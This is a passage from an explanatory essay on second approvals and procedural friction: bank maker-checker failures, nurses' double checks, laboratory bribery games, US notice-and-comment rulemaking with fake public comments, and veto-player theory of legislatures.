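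The monitoring desk, which normally watched clients' orders rather than the bank's own, was covering for colleagues on leave. While European shares fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out why, although they had alerts that could have shown them the cause. By the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two British regulators fined it £61.6 million, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*.

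Only automatic limits stopped part of the order before it reached the trading system. The Bank of England counted 65 of the 711 messages as hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and criticised the rest because traders could easily click through them. The hard blocks applied to individual stocks, and none limited the order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on total value since 2013, and London adopted one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the mistake.

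A limit like this works even when nobody is paying attention, so it is well suited to catching errors that make an order thousands of times too large. It would not stop a trader who meant to sell $5.8 million of shares from selling $58 million instead. A person who knows what the order was for still has to catch mistakes of a plausible size.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Financial Times report, carried in the Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, 2025). An employee entered the sum on a rarely used backup screen and did not delete the row of zeros already in the amount field. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning.

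A third employee discovered the mistake 90 minutes after the credit went through, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. The first two employees had looked at a single entry, while the third was looking at its effect on the accounts. Separation of duties should provide this kind of protection, although here it came after the credit had been made. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

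CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports that no money left the bank, and Citigroup said a payment of that size could not have gone out. That is believable, since the sum was more than thirty times the bank's total assets. But it also means the second approval added nothing in this case. Quartz mentions ten such near misses at the bank in a year, all involving at least $1 billion.

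These mistakes became public because they were so large. Banks don't normally publish the errors that checkers stop, so the three cases can show how second approvals fail but not how often.

### When the authority is forged

A checker may also approve a payment because a fraudster has deceived both employees. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but the call was convincing, and the fraudsters received about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

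One group of criminals controlled all the familiar faces that seemed to confirm the instruction on the call. Citi tells its business customers that a second person may spot a scam that has fooled the first. This is plausible if the second person was not on the call and contacts the finance chief on a number the company already had. If the second person only asks the first whether the finance chief approved the transfer, the answer will be yes, because the first person believes it.

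### Checking medicines at the bedside

Hospitals provide better evidence than banks, because researchers can observe a ward and count both the checks and the errors. In a double check, two nurses verify details such as the patient, drug and dose before giving a medicine. *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* found that 85% of responding hospitals required double checks for intravenous drugs and 83% required them for children's doses.

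A check is independent if the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. If the first nurse says, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?", the second is likely to see five milligrams. Researchers call this a primed check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a signature confirming a check does not show which kind it was.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital, and a reviewer compared their observations with the patients' records. Where hospital policy required a double check, almost every check was primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. These double-checked doses were not clearly less likely to contain an error than the others. Where the policy left the choice to the nurses, errors were less common when they did a double check.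 Nurses may concentrate more on checks they request themselves, but more careful nurses may also request checks more often. Independent checks were too rare for the study to provide much evidence on how well they would work.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with a single check. That is a fall of 29%, but nurses had to do about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. If each check took two minutes of a second nurse's time (an invented figure), preventing one error would take about 39 hours. That could be time well spent for a chemotherapy drug that can kill, but wasted for a mild painkiller. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered much to patients.

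Systematic reviews have not settled whether double-checking reduces errors. One found insufficient evidence that it leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies it compared had not defined an independent check or measured how often nurses did one. If nearly all the checks were primed, meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's result, the weak finding suggests that hospitals' current practice achieves little, but it does not show that a second nurse is useless.

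Simulations show in more detail where the checks go wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors made while teams ordered or prepared a drug were still present when nurses did their double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the mistake. An emergency is a hard test because everyone is in a hurry, but in a calmer exercise, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants did a median of one of the seven parts of a double check, and fewer than half checked the dose.

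*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 units in Italy. Some double-checked preparation only for high-alert drugs, which are those most likely to cause serious harm. These units had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked every drug, and they should have done worst if the checks explained the difference. Staff were also reporting their own errors, and a unit that takes safety seriously may notice and report more of them.

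### Whether two officials are harder to bribe

Requiring two officials to decide together is common advice against corruption, since a briber then has to win over both. Economists have tested it with laboratory games in which one player can offer money to an "official" who may grant a favour in return. Neither player can enforce the deal, so it depends on trust, as real bribery does. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora found that corruption increased when two officials had to decide together. He also found that individual profit was an important consideration in the officials' messages to each other.

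Horten's university seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, reports that a 2015 experiment by Björn Frank and colleagues also found more corruption with joint decisions. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) instead required two people on the briber's side to agree. This made no difference when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly.

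A simple model shows how a second official could make matters worse. Let *q* be the chance that an official is willing to take a bribe, and *s* the chance that the willing one prevails when two officials disagree. The pair takes the bribe with probability

*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose *q* is 30%. If an honest official always blocks the deal, *s* is zero and the pair takes the bribe only 9% of the time. If the willing official wins 70% of the arguments, the pair takes it about 38% of the time, compared with 30% for a single official. In this model the pair is more corrupt than a single official whenever *s* is above one half, whatever *q* is.

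The experiments give a reason to have the two officials each record a decision before they discuss it, and to let either one refuse without having to persuade the other. *Internal Control*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, also lists rotating duties among the usual controls. Rotation gives a corrupt pair less time to learn to trust each other. The experiments don't show that governments should go back to single signatures, because real officials, unlike laboratory players, can lose their jobs or go to prison.

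### Conditions for a useful second approval

These cases give the most support to checks that use separate information. People found the errors at Citigroup by looking at a balance or a risk figure rather than rechecking the entry. A bank could have the checker enter the amount from the customer's original request without seeing the maker's entry, and release the payment only if the two matched. That would probably have stopped the $81 trillion credit. It would not have stopped the Revlon payment, where the figures were right but the settings were wrong, so the checker also needs to see what the transaction will do.

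Checkers need enough time as well. The 2026 review of nurses' double-checking lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. If an organisation requires a second approval for everything, its checkers have too little attention left for the riskiest decisions. Requiring fewer checks and doing them properly may therefore be safer, though the Italian survey is a reminder that nobody has shown this convincingly.

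A checker must also be able to stop the transaction. Barings' auditors could only recommend a change, and everyone in Leeson's back office answered to him. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational risk* (2026), international guidance for banks, says that the risk managers of larger banks should report separately from the businesses whose risks they assess. Even a formal veto can be weak if the maker can choose who uses it. Citi advises its customers to name at least three possible approvers for each payment, which avoids delays when one is away. But if any of them can release a payment, a dishonest maker can wait until the least careful one is on duty.

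The evidence that checkers must be free from punishment is less direct, because none of these studies varied the consequences of refusing. Protection still matters because a checker who refuses a payment annoys a colleague and perhaps a customer the same day, while one who approves a bad payment will usually go unpunished. Managers can make refusing easier by treating mistaken refusals as a normal part of the job. They should not set a quota for refusals, since a checker who never refuses may work with careful makers. Planted errors, like those suggested earlier for nuclear checks, would show whether such a checker is doing the job.

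## Notice-and-comment rulemaking in the United States

A federal agency must usually consult the public before it issues a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, it publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment. Commenters cannot block a rule themselves, as a second approver could, but they can often sue, and a court can void the rule if the agency ignored an important point. An agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule.

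### A rule for steel mills

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new limits on toxic air pollution from steel mills in July 2023. It published the final rule on 3 April 2024, and the rule took effect two months later. The rule covered only eight mills, but the EPA had to follow the same steps as for a rule covering the whole economy.

| Step | What happens | Main form of friction |
|---|---|---|
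| Proposal | The agency publishes the draft rule and its legal basis | Effort-cost |
| Comment window | Anyone can send evidence or objections | Clock-time for the agency, effort-cost for commenters |
| White House review | The president's regulatory office examines significant rules, before the proposal and again before the final rule | Independent-party |
| Final rule | The agency explains its choices and answers significant comments | Effort-cost |
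| Delayed effective date | The rule waits at least 30 days, or 60 if it is a major rule | Clock-time |
| Court review | Judges can void the rule if someone it affects sues | Independent-party |

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets no minimum length for the comment period, though a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days for most rules. A major rule is roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews draft rules and can return them to the agency. OIRA is independent of the agency but answers to the president, who also appoints most agency heads.

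The steel-mill rule was still disputed after EPA had completed every step of the rulemaking process. In June 2024, steel companies and environmental groups both asked EPA to reconsider it. EPA replied that their objections did not require it to do so, but decided to reconsider after President Trump took office. In July 2025, it postponed most of the rule's deadlines to April 2027 through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. It then took comments and confirmed the new deadlines in December 2025.

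EPA later said that the 2024 rule contained several mistakes that the comments had not corrected. *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Rao, 2026), the court opinion that upheld the new deadlines, lists them. EPA had based a smoke limit for planned releases of furnace pressure only on releases that operators knew about at least two hours ahead, when they had time to reduce the pollution, but the limit also applied to releases with no warning. The rule also required mills to take smoke readings at every opening in a building, although EPA had said in the explanation published with it that one opening was enough.

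A careful commenter could perhaps have caught the second mistake. The first was harder to spot without the mills' own data, some of which reached EPA only after the rule was final. This account of the problems comes from new EPA leaders who wanted looser rules. The judges found EPA's explanation reasonable, which is a lower standard than correctness.

### The duty to give reasons

The modern standard for those explanations comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had repealed a requirement that new cars have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Carmakers had planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars, and the agency doubted that these belts would save many lives because people could detach them. The Court held that the repeal was unlawful because,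 even if the agency was right about the belts, it had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to reflect expert judgement. The same test applies to repealing a rule.

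In two cases about postponed EPA rules, the outcome depended on the agency's reason for the delay. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) struck down a 20-month delay because EPA's only justification was that it wanted more time to reconsider. The same court accepted longer deadlines for steel mills because EPA explained, standard by standard, why the mills could not comply in time.

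In the 1970s the D.C. Circuit overturned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste because it thought the procedure had not tested the government's evidence thoroughly enough. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that an agency may offer more procedure than the law requires but courts may not normally impose it. *State Farm* weakened this limit in practice. Judges can still demand reasons for a rule, so an agency that does not know which gap a judge might find has an incentive to collect more evidence and answer more comments than the APA seems to require.

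### Whose comments change rules

In a 2006 study, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 little-publicized rules from four agencies. She recorded whether the comments on each rule asked for more or less regulation, and whether the final rule moved in that direction from the proposal. The final rules tended to move the way commenters wanted, especially when commenters agreed with one another.

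She and Jason Webb Yackee then compared the influence of businesses with that of other commenters, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules. They found that business comments influenced the final rules, but found no such influence for other commenters. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

These studies show an association, but commenters may have asked for changes the agency already intended to make. Businesses may also have succeeded because they knew more about what a rule would cost or whether it would work. Either way, although anyone can comment, most of the influence seems to have gone to people who could afford to write a technical comment.

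Some of industry's influence comes before the comment period. In a 2011 article, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, the same kind of rule as the one for steel mills. Before EPA published the proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups. Industry also sent about four-fifths of the later comments, and public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Studies that compare a proposal with the final rule miss any influence industry had on the proposal itself.

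The number of comments varies widely, from one to more than 120,000 among the interim final rules in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Large numbers of comments don't necessarily require much work from the agency, because it can answer a million copies of the same letter with one paragraph. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at EPA and found the agency less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments.

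### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Fake comments supported both sides. A group funded by large broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. The marketing firms it hired were supposed to recruit real supporters, for example with gift cards or prize draws, but several copied names and addresses from old lists instead. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

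Writing a comment used to take enough effort to show that the sender cared, but the student's software made it almost effortless. The comments had less effect on the outcome than their number suggests, because the FCC was not deciding the matter by counting them. It said it had considered the arguments rather than the totals, and it repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017. A court later upheld most of the decision.

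The fraud still did harm. Some people discovered comments filed in their names supporting a policy they opposed, and genuine comments became harder to find. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, looked only at the roughly 800,000 comments that did not match any form letter and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. This is poor evidence of what the public thought, since people who write their own comments tend to hold strong views. Excluding form letters is also a less reliable way to find genuine comments now that AI can write a different comment for every name.

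An agency could require commenters to prove their identity, but that would discourage some genuine commenters, including employees who want to criticise their own industry anonymously. An agency that needs only the information in a comment can check it without knowing who sent it. Identity matters more when an agency treats comments as a measure of support, which the procedure was never designed to produce.

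### Has procedure frozen rulemaking?

In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified". Agencies spent years preparing a defence of each rule because they had to satisfy judges, White House economists and hostile lawyers. He feared that they would avoid updating old rules, or would issue informal guidance without public comment instead. The car safety agency in the *State Farm* case seemed to fit this account, because it had shifted much of its effort from new safety standards to recalls of defective cars.

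Yackee and Yackee tested the idea on large numbers of rules. In 2010 they found that extra procedural requirements did not seriously prevent agencies from acting, and that rules subject to them often came out sooner, though this advantage shrank or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. In a 2012 study of the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, they found that the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly after courts and presidents had added procedural requirements.

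The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied that most of the Interior Department's rules were too minor to test the thesis. He had a point, because an average over all rules can hide long delays in the important ones. According to GAO, only 4% of the more than 27,000 rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 were major. An earlier GAO study found that between 1981 and 2010, workplace safety and health standards took more than seven years on average, and one took 19 years.

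Even those figures don't isolate the effect of procedure. Workplace standards also require difficult science, and an agency may slow down deliberately. Rachel Potter's *Bending the Rules* (2019) found that agencies speed up or delay their rules depending on how friendly Congress, the president and the courts are. Data on published rules also omit rules that agencies never started because they expected a long fight. McGarity was partly worried about these rules, which are almost impossible to count.

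### The case against more procedure

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argues that lawyers too readily assume that more procedure makes government fairer and more legitimate. He says that people also judge a government by whether it protects them, and that each new requirement makes protecting them harder. Procedure can also help the interests it should restrain, since well-funded companies are best able to use it. Bagley would keep only the requirements whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

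One reply is that the same requirements restrain an administration that wants to abolish protections. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity counted more than 200 court decisions on the first Trump administration's regulatory policies, and the administration lost over three-quarters of them. Bagley answers that the protection is lopsided. An agency has to defend a new rule in detail but can usually leave a danger unregulated without explaining why, so making rules harder to issue and to repeal favours existing law.

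Another reply is that people without lobbyists would have even less influence if agencies did not have to consult them. The evidence on who comments weakens this argument but does not refute it. A small group may comment on only one rule in ten, but if it points out a serious mistake, the agency must respond, and a court may later review whether the response made sense.

Bagley's argument seems strongest against requirements that judges enforce without asking whether the missing step mattered. For example, a court struck down the click-to-cancel rule because the agency had skipped a required analysis. Judges could instead ask whether the omission might have changed the result. But that is hard to know when the missing step was consultation, because nobody can say what commenters would have told the agency.

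### When agencies skip the comments

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". For example, an aviation agency that learns of a deadly fault does not have to collect comments while passengers remain at risk. The law also exempts whole categories of rules, including those on military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and an agency's own procedures.

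GAO counted 128 major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, about 11% of all major rules. Of these, 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless someone objects. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of the interim final rules. They issued almost half of the 128 in response to COVID-19.

The 11% is probably an undercount. GAO looked for rules that agencies labelled as interim or direct, so it would have missed any that they called final. An earlier GAO study, which did not depend on these labels, found that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010.

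Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules after issuing them, and received comments on 109. But 64 of the 116 never led to a further final rule, where an agency would normally respond to comments. Some of these were emergency measures that soon stopped mattering. In other cases, the agency may have had little reason to reopen a rule that was already working.

The figures for the second Trump administration are less complete. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) found that six agencies skipped public comment for 182 of roughly 600 final rules, or about 30%, in the administration's first six months. The report was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the administration. The share is lower than GAO's older figure for ordinary rules, so it does not by itself show that agencies skipped comment more often than before.

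Which rules skip prior notice and comment may matter more than how many do. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) counted 60 rules that did so in June 2026. Most were temporary rules that imposed few duties, while seven interim final rules contained 162 of the group's 198 duties. One of the seven set out the national Medicaid work requirement, though Congress had told the agency to use an interim rule.

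### What the courts did

Courts have traditionally treated good cause as an exception for emergencies and read it narrowly. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, explain that this offers less protection than it seems to, because an interim rule takes effect at once while a lawsuit takes months. If the agency takes comments and issues a final rule before the court decides, the court may never rule on whether the agency was allowed to issue the interim rule without taking comments first.

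Environmental groups argued that EPA had no good cause for its interim rule on steel mills, but EPA had replaced the rule by the time the court decided, more than a year later. The judges dismissed this part of the case as moot, reasoning that even if EPA had broken the law, the usual remedy was to make it take comments, which it had already done. The same court had also dismissed a challenge to an interim rule that postponed limits on methane from oil and gas sites. The mootness rule makes sense in a single case, but it lets agencies act first and consult later at little legal risk.

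Comments that arrive after a rule takes effect may also carry less weight, because by then companies have adjusted their plans and the agency has publicly committed itself. EPA's final steel-mill rule confirmed the interim deadlines, but one example cannot show whether the agency gave the comments less weight or its first decision was right.

Challengers have won when the agency skipped a required step and did not fix the omission. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down a Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves and ovens, according to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*. The Department of Energy had used a direct final rule, a method meant for uncontroversial changes, although it knew that many states had opposed a similar proposal in 2023. The case shows a weakness in letting the department itself decide whether an objection is serious enough to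 require withdrawing the rule.

A federal court in Washington also voided much of a February 2026 interim rule on immigration appeals. The government had called the rule a matter of internal procedure, but under it many people facing deportation would automatically have lost their appeals. The government also relied on the foreign affairs exception to notice and comment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had declared in March 2025 that efforts to control immigration and the border qualified, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*. The judge said this reading would exempt nearly every immigration rule. The government has appealed.

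Court rulings against unlawful rules may soon protect fewer people. The APA requires judges to "set aside" unlawful agency actions, which courts have long understood to mean voiding a rule for everyone. In 2022 the Biden administration argued that judges could set a rule aside only for the people who had sued, a position Chief Justice John Roberts called "fairly radical", according to National Law Review's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*. The Trump administration has now asked the Supreme Court to decide the question (Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*). If judges may not void rules for everyone, an agency that unlawfully skips comments could keep applying the rule to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

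### The April 2025 memorandum

On 9 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it. His memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, lists ten Supreme Court decisions that agencies were to use to identify such regulations. It argues that enforcing an unlawful rule is clearly contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal.

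That argument works if a court has already struck down the rule, because the agency then has nothing to decide. But the memorandum also lets an agency decide on its own that a rule is unlawful, by applying a court decision about something else. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that such an agency usually still has choices, such as repealing only part of the rule. In *State Farm*, the agency lost because it had overlooked such an option.

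As of mid-2026, few agencies had relied on the memorandum's theory. Hart-Curran and Kranz found no widespread use of it, and GAO says its longer-term effect is not yet known. Agencies may have expected courts to strike down repeals made on this basis, though none seems to have said so. They have continued to remove or postpone rules in other ways, many of which also avoid prior comment.

In April 2025, the Department of Energy repealed a limit on water flow from showerheads within a week of a presidential order to do so. The department's only stated reason was the order. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost every showerhead on sale already met the limit. The government used a similar justification when it paused permits for wind energy. In December 2025, a court in Massachusetts held that an instruction from the president was not a sufficient explanation for that pause.

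EPA also asked the D.C. Circuit to void the agency's 2024 limit on soot, which would have removed the rule without a new rulemaking. The court refused in June 2026, saying that EPA's arguments "lack merit", according to Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). The limit stays in force for now. To relax it, EPA will probably have to publish a proposal and explain why the earlier estimate of 4,500 avoided deaths should not decide the matter.

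### Whether the procedure prevents bad rules

Nobody knows how many bad rules notice and comment prevents. Researchers can count comments and changes to the text, but a change may make a rule worse. To measure the benefit, they would have to compare similar rules issued with and without prior comment, and check years later how well each had worked. Agencies choose which rules to issue without it, often in emergencies, so the two groups differ from the start. Agencies also seldom check whether an old rule achieved what they had predicted.

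Consultation that delays a beneficial rule must improve it enough to make up for the benefits lost in the meantime. Suppose a rule issued today would save 100 lives a year until its replacement in ten years. If consultation takes two years, the rule has only eight years to work, so it must save 125 lives a year to save as many in total. More generally, with a delay of *d* years and a replacement date *T* years away, consultation has to increase the rule's annual benefit by a factor of *T*/(*T* − *d*). Comments on a technical rule might achieve a 25% improvement, but no study shows that they typically do. If the original rule would have done more harm than good, the delay is itself a benefit.

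In July 2025 EPA postponed pollution limits for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces, without first taking public comment, because it said the deadlines were infeasible. A few months later it withdrew the postponement, having concluded that the plants faced no significant immediate problem. In November the president exempted all of them for two years on the ground that the timetable was impossible to meet. Hart-Curran and Kranz think that ordinary notice and comment might have produced one reasoned decision. It might have prevented EPA's first reversal, but the president could still have exempted the plants from even a carefully considered rule, because his power to do so does not depend on comments.

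## Second chambers, supermajorities and other veto points

An American federal law is harder to make than a regulation, because the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must normally all agree, although a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the president. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a law or policy. Many democracies have several, and some of their designers wanted lawmaking to be slow.

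### Madison's case for a senate

James Madison defended the proposed US Senate in *The Federalist 62* (1788), an essay that historians generally attribute to him. He argued that large single assemblies tend to give in to "sudden and violent passions". A second chamber could correct this only if it did not share the weakness, so he wanted it to be smaller and its members to serve longer.

Madison also expected a senate to make it harder for corrupt politicians to betray the public, since they would need to control two bodies instead of one. He thought this protection would be stronger the more the two bodies differed, much as two checkers are more useful if they don't make the same mistakes. He blamed many of the country's bad laws on ignorance rather than bad intentions, and expected senators with long terms to have time to learn about legislation.

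He also worried that laws changed too often. A merchant won't invest in a new trade if the next legislature may ban it, while rich and well-informed people can profit from following every change. Bagley's complaint about modern rulemaking is almost the opposite, because he thinks well-funded companies gain most from extra procedure. Both could be right, since unstable laws and complicated procedures each reward people who have the resources to keep track of them.

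In *The Federalist 63*, Madison added that the public sometims demands measures it will soon regret, and that a senate could delay these until people calmed down. Athens, he wrote, had condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and put up statues to them the next. Madison was applying the argument from hot states to a whole nation, and he saw one of its limits. He expected violent passions to spread less easily in a large country but false stories to survive longer there, which would make a delay less useful.

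Madison's historical evidence was thin. He claimed that no republic had lasted long without a senate, but his only examples were Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and he admitted that they differed from America in important ways. He also conceded that requiring both chambers to agree could do harm as well as good. He accepted that risk because he thought American governments passed too many laws too easily, a view that readers in other times or countries may not share.

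### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed a theory of this trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which future votes will go against her.

A member of a group will sometimes suffer from decisions that other members make, and Buchanan and Tullock call this harm external costs. These costs are highest if any one member can act for everyone. If any resident could order repairs to her own street at the city's expense, for example, people would order too many and everyone would pay for them. External costs fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because each member can then block any decision that would harm her.

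Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock also include the value of good agreements that the group never reaches. If only some members have to agree, anyone who asks for too much can be replaced by someone else. Near unanimity, almost everybody has to agree, so each member can hold out for a large share of the gain. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, points out that dictatorship would be the best rule if these were the only costs.

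The best rule makes the sum of the two costs as small as possible. Buchanan and Tullock draw the curves without giving them exact formulas, but a simple version shows how they work. Let *x* be the share of the group that must agree, and suppose that external costs are *A*(1 − *x*)² and decision-making costs are *Bx*². The total is lowest when

*x* = *A*/(*A* + *B*)

With invented values of 100 for *A* and 50 for *B*, two-thirds of the group should have to agree. If bad decisions could do three times as much harm, *A* would be 300 and the best threshold would rise to about 86%. Buchanan and Tullock likewise favour something close to unanimity when a decision could severely harm individuals. They mention towns that may require nearly all the neighbours to consent before changing the permitted use of land.

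A unanimity rule protects people from the group's decisions, but not from the consequences of doing nothing. If a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing and the factory's owner can veto any limit, the smoke can continue. A strict voting rule is therefore safest when the existing situation is tolerable for everyone.

### What veto players can block

Buchanan and Tullock's curves depend on how many people must agree, but it also matters who they are. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of veto players, the people or groups whose agreement is needed to change policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous, as their views move further apart, and as the members of each become more united.

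Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, and each veto player wants the policy as close as possible to her own favourite point. Three veto players have their favourites at 2, 5 and 8. If the policy is at 6, the player at 8 rejects any lower number and the other two reject any higher one. The same deadlock occurs at every point between 2 and 8. But if the policy is at 9, all three would accept a move to any point between 7 and 9.

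| Veto players at | Policies nobody can change | What could replace a policy at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 | 2 to 8 | Anything between 7 and 9 |
| 2, 5, 6 and 8 | 2 to 8 | Anything between 7 and 9 |
| 2, 5, 8 and 10 | 2 to 10 | Nothing |

A fourth player at 6 makes no difference, because the players at 2 and 8 already block every change she would block. Tsebelis says they "absorb" her. A fourth player at 10 extends the deadlock to policies between 8 and 10. Counting veto players can therefore be misleading, since three who disagree strongly may prevent more change than ten who mostly agree.

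The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the policy starts at 10, the original three players would all accept anything between 6 and 10. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the player at 2 would propose a point just above 6, and the player at 8 would propose 8. Real politicians can also trade support on one issue for support on another, which sometimes breaks a deadlock that would hold if they considered each issue alone.

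The veto player model does not distinguish good policies from bad ones, and *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) takes no general position on whether policy stability is desirable. Tsebelis expects a country with many veto players to keep its deficits at the level it is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Stability protects established civil rights, but it would also have protected apartheid.

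Friction in the legislature may also shift some decisions to courts and bureaucracies, where fewer people have to agree. If lawmakers can't agree on a new law, they can't easily overrule a judge or an official who reinterprets the old one. Tsebelis therefore expects courts and bureaucracies to be more active where there are many veto players.

### Ways to require wider agreement

Testa's research review *Bicameralism* reports that about a third of the world's countries have two legislative chambers. Of the 25 two-chamber democracies it compares, the second chamber can amend bills in 15 and can only accept or reject them in the other ten. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot normally stop them, so it mainly adds clock-time friction.

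A second chamber that represents the same voters as the first adds little in the standard models, because the two tend to want the same thing. Sweden, Denmark and New Zealand abolished their second chambers in the second half of the twentieth century.

A supermajority rule instead requires more votes within one body. Suppose the 100 US senators are ordered from left to right by their views on some policy. If a change needs 60 votes, nobody can move a policy that lies between the views of the 41st and the 60th senator. If it needs 67, the range runs from the 34th to the 67th. The senators at the ends of the range act as veto players, though the rule doesn't name them.

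The US Senate in effect requires a supermajority for most bills because of the filibuster. Bills pass by simple majority, but a minority can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 votes. David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency as when control was divided. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) uses the filibuster to explain this result, arguing that important bills usually need some votes from the other party either way. This is plausible, though he was explaining a result that his theory would not otherwise have led people to expect.

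He also writes that 40 senators can block a bill, but it takes 41. The difference mattered in December 2009, when Republicans held 40 seats and the Democrats passed their health reform through the Senate with 60 votes. The majority can avoid the filibuster on certain budget bills, which need only a simple majority. Congress passed the national Medicaid work requirement this way in 2025, with the vice-president breaking a tie in the Senate.

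Absences can create a supermajority rule by accident. Some votes require a majority of all members, including those who are away. If a share *a* of the members is absent, the share of those present who must vote yes is

0.5/(1 − *a*)

When a measure needs the votes of half of all members, absences raise the share of those present who must agree. If a third of the members are absent, three-quarters of the rest must agree, and if half are absent, the vote must be unanimous. Tsebelis notes that the European Parliament sometimes failed to make amendments for this reason, and that its leaders moved important votes to Wednesdays, when more members attended.

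Sweden protects its constitution by requiring parliament to adopt an amendment twice in the same words, with a general election between the two votes. Normally at least nine months must pass between the proposal's introduction and the election, so a government can't rush an amendment through just before people vote. If the election changes who holds the majority, the old and new parliaments act like two veto players. If it doesn't, the same parties get their amendment after a delay, but voters have had a chance to stop them.

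### Effects on policy, spending and the quality of laws

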